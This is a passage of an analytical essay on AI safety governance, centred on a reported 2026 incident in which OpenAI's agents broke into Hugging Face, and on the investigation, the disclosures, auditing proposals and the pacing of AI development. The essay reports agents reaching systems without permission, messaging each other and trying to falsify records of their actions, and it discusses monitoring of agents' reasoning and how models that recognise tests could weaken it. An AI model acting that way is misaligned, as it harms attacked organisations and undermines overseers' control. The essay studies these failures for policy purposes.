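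These agents acted as soon as they could, unlike the aeroplanes in the thought experiment, which waited until they were everywhere. Many of the agents wrote down that they were breaking the rules, and a few refused to take part. The case is good evidence that AI agents will act against instructions to achieve a narrow goal, but it provides little evidence about whether some other AI would hide such behaviour for years.

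The dates below come from OpenAI's account and from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, and the staff on call decide not to stop the evaluation |
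| 5–8 July | After an outage, security staff repair the system and OpenAI resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | An alert about the agents' activity leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts that its agents were involved |

OpenAI disclosed its part within two days of the alert on 19 July, but about eight weeks after its staff first saw the behaviour. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company learned its agents were to blame when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

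According to OpenAI's report, training had sometimes rewarded the model for solutions it reached by probing or breaking into its surroundings, which probably taught it to do more of the same. The company had also left off safeguards that it uses with customers. In later experiments, using the instructions and software from the public version of ChatGPT made such behaviour more than 100 times rarer.

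OpenAI paused some training, and on 26 August it was still holding back its largest planned run until it had more evidence that its models would behave as intended. It now requires another system to monitor the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. If one of the most severe alarms sounds, staff should stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also wrote clearer rules on who can halt a run. Such rules might have helped on 27 June.

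### An investigation on the company's terms

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to control such systems. The three spent six days at OpenAI, unpaid, and received more than a thousand complete records of what agents had done. They published their findings on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack, whereas an aviation inquiry often takes more than a year.

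OpenAI limited what the investigators could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. This largely excluded the warnings in May and June, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the planned reforms. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report, though the investigators wrote that they had disclosed any removal important to their conclusions.

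One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for these terms and called for the access and editorial independence that American air-accident investigators have. METR also wants more access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators need to run the models themselves, interview staff, search the training data for similar incidents and, ideally, retrain a model without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. Air-accident investigators can't do anything comparable with an aircraft, so investigators with full access might learn more about an AI failure than about many crashes.

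### What came to light afterwards

Within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also broken into real systems during tests, according to Axios. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in badly configured tests going back to April, so the public learned of the earliest breach at least three months after it happened. In August Anthropic said it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

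OpenAI then began publishing reports under a new disclosure policy. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first batch in September. That month, the company also admitted that agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways (*OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, Global News, 2026). Another batch in October involved financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of these incidents critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

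California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The office also alleges that agents entered government databases holding sensitive health information. OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly and that every major AI laboratory has the same problem. No court has tested the allegations. Two days later, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, confirmed a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over agents that may have entered banks' networks, according to Soha's *Arizona điều tra OpenAI về AI agent tự hành* (2026).

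A count of 80 incidents can't show whether AI agents are becoming safer. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many runs it made, so outsiders can't calculate an accident rate. The count may also rise because OpenAI is searching harder for incidents. A company that faces lawsuits over what it discloses has a reason to search less. American aviation deals with that problem by waiving penalties for many mistakes that people report promptly, but AI companies have no such general protection.

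Other responses have been voluntary. OpenAI had planned to release a model in October but shelved it after the model did not reliably stay within its instructions in internal tests. In September, six technology companies promised internal controls and outside auditors in an accord signed at the White House, but no court can enforce it.

Customers do not seem to have left. Press reports based on unnamed sources put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in late September, compared with just over $40 billion in August reports. Those figures are uncertain and don't measure how many people used its products, but they show no sign of the collapse in confidence that Wooldridge fears. Nobody is known to have died in these incidents, and no film of them exists.

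### When warnings become routine

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the phrase "normalization of deviance" to describe how people come to accept warning signs as routine because no disaster has followed yet. She developed the idea by studying the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. Engineers had found that hot gas was damaging rubber seals in the booster rockets, but the damage seemed more acceptable each time a shuttle came back safely. The night before the launch, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals fail, and managers overruled them. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard.

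In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies are at risk of the same process. They identify four causes in the *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and Boeing 737 MAX accidents, and find each of them in AI.

| Cause | Earlier example | Their claim about AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to produce | NASA's critics had to prove that a launch was unsafe | People who want a delay have to win over people who want speed |
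| Confidence from past success | Shuttles had returned with damaged seals | Each release without a catastrophe makes the next seem safer |
| Information that does not reach decision-makers | Operators at Three Mile Island handled faults informally, without reporting them | Safety researchers' concerns may not affect release decisions |
| Weak outside oversight | Boeing's employees did much of the regulator's work | Companies write and enforce their own safety policies |

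The Hugging Face attack fits the third row best. One OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages in May, but the people who handled the July outage did not understand what the messages meant. That may have been poor communication more than normalization, which requires people to know about a warning and get used to it. The decision to continue after the 27 June alarm looks more like normalization, though one decision can't establish a habit.

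Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that because they chose three disasters, their cases show how the process works but not how often it ends in disaster. Many organisations under commercial pressure may have drifted in the same way and then corrected themselves. They also acknowledge that AI companies discuss their own dangers much more than NASA or Boeing did, and that departing researchers and revised safety policies could equally be signs that the companies are learning.

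They propose a way to tell whether a company is learning or normalizing danger. Changes to its safety policy should follow new information about safety if it is learning, but follow competitors' moves and become more permissive if it is normalizing danger. OpenAI's new monitoring rules followed an incident and are stricter, which counts as learning. A fairer test would be whether the rules stay in place after a competitor releases a better model.

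### Outside auditors

Barkett and colleagues want investigators and evaluators whom the companies neither pay nor control. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), published in January before the attacks, proposes a detailed system of outside checks. Auditors would see confidential information, check a company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with relevant standards. They would examine the whole company, including its use of unreleased models. An audit limited to products on sale would have missed the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

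Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. They recommend the first, which is the best that outside auditors do today, as the minimum for frontier developers. They want the leading companies to reach the second soon. It gives auditors more access and relies less on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues admit that the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

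An auditor who depends on a company for fees may hesitate to fail it, so the proposal includes a body to supervise auditors and limits on moving between auditing jobs and jobs at the audited companies. Congress created a similar body for financial auditors in 2002, after the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose auditors had approved its accounts. Some of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that might carry out the audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which grew out of William Merrill's electrical laboratory. These contributors know the work, but they may benefit if audits become compulsory.

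Audits would also help when models recognise tests. Auditors can examine records of who saw an alarm, how long they took to respond and whether they had the authority to stop a run, and these records don't change if the AI notices it is being audited. Such an audit can show whether anyone would be able to act if a model were unsafe, though not that the model is safe.

### How well the feedback works

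People who are hopeful about AI can point out that the failures of 2026 were small enough to survive and have already produced detailed reports, new safeguards and lawsuits. In November OpenAI announced that researchers from four outside organisations would work with its internal systems. According to the business magazine *Inc. Russia*, they will see material including experimental models, training data and monitoring systems.

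Pessimists can answer that OpenAI still sets the terms. Apollo Research, one of the four, may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons. AI now has a fair amount of evidence and some published findings, but unlike aviation, it has no regulator that routinely requires every developer to fix the problems found. California's lawsuit might force changes at one company, but only after a court has ruled.

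*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning that might be the last. One reason to take this seriously is that OpenAI's main new safeguard relies on reading what agents write as they reason. The company says its current monitoring would have flagged the attack more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but it is easier to design an alarm for an incident that has already happened. The agents in July tried to falsify the record of their actions but made little attempt to disguise their reasoning. If later models recognise more tests and write less about them, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, monitoring will detect less. Disclosed incidents could then become rarer whether or not the agents had become safer.

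## Whether AI will develop slowly enough for the old remedies

Steamboat passengers waited 36 years after the first deadly explosion for an inspection law that worked. Riverboats still used the same basic kind of boiler by then, so the law suited the boilers in use. Premise 4 of the hopeful argument, that the old causes of improvement can work on AI, assumes that legislators and engineers will again have enough time.

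### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, think AI will develop slowly enough for the old remedies to work. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They consider AI important, but call it "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic measures and that will change society over decades.

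*AI as Normal Technology* separates four stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language model. Innovation turns a method into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is its spread through society, which may require new laws and ways of working. In an example from Narayanan's World Bank conference slides of the same title, language models are the method, an AI code editor is a product, and people who use the editor to make simple apps are early adopters. With diffusion, everyone might have software tailored to them.

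Invention can be fast even when the later stages are slow. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first generating station, electric motors did little for American productivity. Factory owners gained much only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where errors can do serious harm, because developers there can't learn quickly by trial and error. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but their development took more than two decades because each version had to be safe enough before its makers could try it on more roads. Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit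 another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

One of their examples is evidence for the opposite view. The medical software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It used whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly "predicting" what doctors already knew. This is a good reason for hospitals to adopt such tools slowly, but hundreds of American hospitals were using this one before outside researchers published its failure rate in 2021.

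Amar Bhidé, a professor of health policy at Columbia University, had made a similar argument in 2024 in *The New Emperor's Old Clothes*. He writes that steam engines, aircraft and antibiotics developed gradually, as many people in many places found and solved unforeseen problems. Courts and legislatures adapted along the way, often one case at a time. He considers the atomic bomb a misleading comparison for AI because the Manhattan Project was an exception, a single, rushed military programme. AI researchers, by contrast, have worked for seven decades, and 40 years passed between an early IBM chess program and IBM's defeat of the world champion in 1997.

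Bhidé also relies on his own experience with ChatGPT, which he tried in December 2022 and found useless for editing a book. That experience is now badly out of date. His history is better evidence, but it applies more to the AI in cameras and fuel-injection systems than to frontier AI. A handful of companies are racing each other to build frontier models in data centres costing billions of dollars. In those respects, frontier AI looks more like the Manhattan Project than he allows.

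### Resilience instead of drastic control

If change is slow, governments can prepare for harm instead of trying to keep powerful AI out of most people's hands. Narayanan and Kapoor call the first approach resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb a shock and keep working. They call the second nonproliferation, which includes requiring licences to build models and banning their publication. They think such rules would fail because the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. The rules would also leave everyone dependent on a few companies' models, so one flaw could expose everyone.

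They prefer to put defences at the targets of an attack. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't determine whether a marketing department or a fraudster will send it. Email filters, secure browsers and trained staff can stop the fraud whoever wrote the message.

Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements, compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, which they think would help however AI develops. They are more cautious about encouraging openly available models, because they concede that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. Since they support some new rules now, the review of their essay on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars review each other's work, is too simple in describing it as an argument that new AI safety laws would be premature.

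Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified how far slow adoption protects people. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted their account of jobs but not of danger. They replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that their accounts of jobs and danger rest on different arguments. A company has to reorganise before AI replaces its staff, but an attacker can use a new model at once. The danger therefore depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders.

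In that reply they also call a government measure "extraordinary" if it acts on harm that is only anticipated, restricts someone other than the wrongdoer, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. They cite encryption as a warning from history. The American government restricted the export of encryption software for fear of criminals but later relented, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

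Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change will not be smooth by default and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. They also admit that governments have neglected resilience, which needs legislation, money and many agencies working together, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies.

Slow adoption makes that problem worse. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt useful AI may take as long to adopt AI defences, while its attackers face no such delay. Resilience also helps only if people can recover, so it doesn't protect against mistakes that can't be undone.

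### How fast capabilities are growing

The opposing case starts from how quickly models' abilities have grown. METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, so it doubled nearly six times in 29 months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a figure of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

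In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, but about 196 days since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), using the stricter standard of an 80 percent success rate. Anthropic's estimate is roughly four months.

METR later corrected an error that had inflated recent models' scores by up to a fifth. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and the best models had reached that limit by spring 2026, so these figures can't show whether the trend has continued. A model that fails half the time is also far less reliable than a hospital would need to leave it unsupervised.

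AI's growing part in AI research might speed up development further. Anthropic estimates, using ratings made by its own models, that Claude "led" less than 1 percent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 percent in August, under human supervision. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports less impressive results from an outside test, in which AI agents worked on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

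Simple arithmetic shows why the effect could stay small for a long time and then grow quickly. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the work in no time at all, and people do the rest at their old speed. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of

1/(1 − *s*)

Research goes about 1.3 times as fast when a quarter of the work is automated, 5 times as fast at 80 percent, and 20 times as fast at 95 percent. The last few tasks that need people therefore matter most, and those may include judging whether a result is any good. These figures also ignore the time research spends waiting for experiments to run.

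### Why both sides can cite true figures

The Census Bureau regularly asks American firms whether they use AI. The share saying yes rose from 18 to 22 percent over eight months between late 2025 and the summer of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). The share grew by about a fifth in that time, while the length of task that models can complete would have quadrupled if it doubled every four months.

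The two measures are not strictly comparable, because a share of firms can't exceed 100 percent, while task length has no limit. The survey also counts a firm that drafts advertisements with a chatbot the same as one that has handed its accounting over to AI. Use can be much lighter than the number of users suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study from August 2024 in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours.

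There is therefore evidence for both gradual change (the adoption figures) and upheaval (the task lengths). Which evidence matters depends on how the harm would come about. Mistaken diagnoses, unfair hiring and lost jobs increase as more organisations use AI, so the adoption figures matter for these. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply on LessWrong, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but objects that AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has.

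Attackers can turn new capabilities into harm without waiting for anyone else. So can AI developers, who use their own models first and most heavily. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its products and systems in May 2026, when most American firms did not use AI at all. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that risks arise mainly from deploying AI, not from developing it, and that a system has to perform well in minor tasks before anyone gives it important ones. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal test, and nobody had given them that access, so slow adoption by hospitals and banks would not have prevented the attack.

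### Forty-two doublings between two laws

Congress passed its first steamboat inspection law in 1838 and an effective one in 1852. Those 14 years equal 42 doublings at four months each. The table compares that gap with others between a problem and its legal remedy. The last column uses a doubling time of seven months, close to METR's estimate for the whole period since 2019.

| Interval | Length | Doublings at 4 months | Doublings at 7 months |
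|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths to the American drug law of 1938 | about 9 months | 2 | 1 |
| First Comet crash to the British cabin-testing rule | 30 months | 7.5 | 4 |
| Proposal of the European Union's AI Act to its first duties for high-risk uses | 80 months | 20 | 11 |
| First steamboat Act to the second | 14 years | 42 | 24 |

This comparison of pace can't be a forecast. Forty-two doublings multiply a number by about 4.4 trillion, which would turn a one-hour task into one that takes a person 500 million years. The trend will break long before then, and METR's record covers only about seven years. Also, a model that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous.

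The mismatch in speed is still a problem, because a legislature that moved as slowly as it did on the steamboat Acts would produce rules for models that nobody used any more. Rules that set a test, like the one for airliner cabins, stay useful longer than rules that set a number, like the steamboats' pressure limit. Legislators can also act quickly when they already have a bill, as the drug law shows.

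### Amodei's case for slowing down

If political institutions can't move faster, AI companies could slow development. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compared these institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He later argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up.

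He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

His first reason is hard to confirm from outside Anthropic. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single index of AI capability. The best score rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model of September 2026. That is close to the 14 points a year that Epoch reports for the whole period since September 2024. Progress has been fast, but the index shows no sudden jump. Amodei may have seen something inside the company that public tests don't measure, or the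 index may be too coarse to show it.

Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack, so he thinks researchers would now know what to do with "an extra year or two". Under his three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, then companies in democracies would agree on standards and limits, and then governments would try to include authoritarian states. He does not want to wait for legislation because laws take time and AI is moving quickly, according to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

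By November, Amodei was also calling for a law limiting the speed of recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI builds its own successor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still rejects a halt as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then get ahead. Under his proposal, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a developer would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the authorities could extend the wait. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version, during which it may still use the model for safety and security research. It has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027.

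A wait of sixty to ninety days would have been long enough for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but most aviation inquiries take longer. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, the wait would also end before one doubling.

Critics who fear superintelligence consider the plan too weak. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and says the company encourages others to race by competing at the front. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei also has a commercial interest, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and a rule that binds its competitors would reduce the disadvantage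 of its own caution. There is still a good argument for binding every company, because one that slows down alone falls behind and may achieve little.

### One model with many uses

Steam boilers were easier to regulate because they all made steam, and the failure inspectors most feared was a burst shell. A single frontier model may write software for a bank, advise patients and sort job applications. Each use can go wrong in its own ways and often has its own regulator, but no agency in the United States has general authority over the model itself.

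Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should mostly regulate how AI is used. They point out that uses differ greatly even within one industry. An insurer might use AI to refuse claims, which can ruin somebody, or to read scanned forms, which rarely hurts anyone. Existing regulators know their industries and can punish carelessness, as California did when it suspended Cruise's permit for self-driving cars. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that such pressure helped Waymo, which was more careful, to win.

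The old remedies haven't worked for social media. When a car hits someone, people can usually tell whose product failed, but researchers still disagree about how much harm social media feeds have done, and regulators have been slow to act. Some uses of AI will be more like social media than cars.

Regulating the model itself suits different dangers. If hospitals and banks use products built on the same faulty model, their regulators might each see only a few puzzling errors. Aviation regulators use both approaches. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, points out that the American authorities approve an aeroplane's design and also make rules about who may fly it, how to maintain it and where it may land.

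Current AI law has parts of both.

| Law | What it regulates | Main duties | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | uses such as hiring and credit scoring | manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight | from December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose rules | models, with extra duties usually above 10²⁵ training operations | document the model; for the largest, assess and reduce serious risks | since August 2025 |
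| California's SB 53 | models above 10²⁶ training operations | publish a safety plan, report serious incidents | since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | frontier models | similar to California's | from January 2027 |

The European dates for high-risk uses are later than the original ones, which lawmakers postponed in July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). In the United States, Congress has passed no general law on frontier models. Agencies apply older laws to particular uses; for example, the Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices that contain AI. None of the three laws in the table requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model.

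Amodei's proposed law would go further than any of them. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that it would cover only frontier companies and would base its thresholds on a model's capabilities, not computing power, though he gives no numbers. Companies would have to assess the risks when they start training a model or using it internally, and regulators could block either. A rule about uses would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because no customer was using them. California already requires the largest developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it gives officials no power to stop that use.
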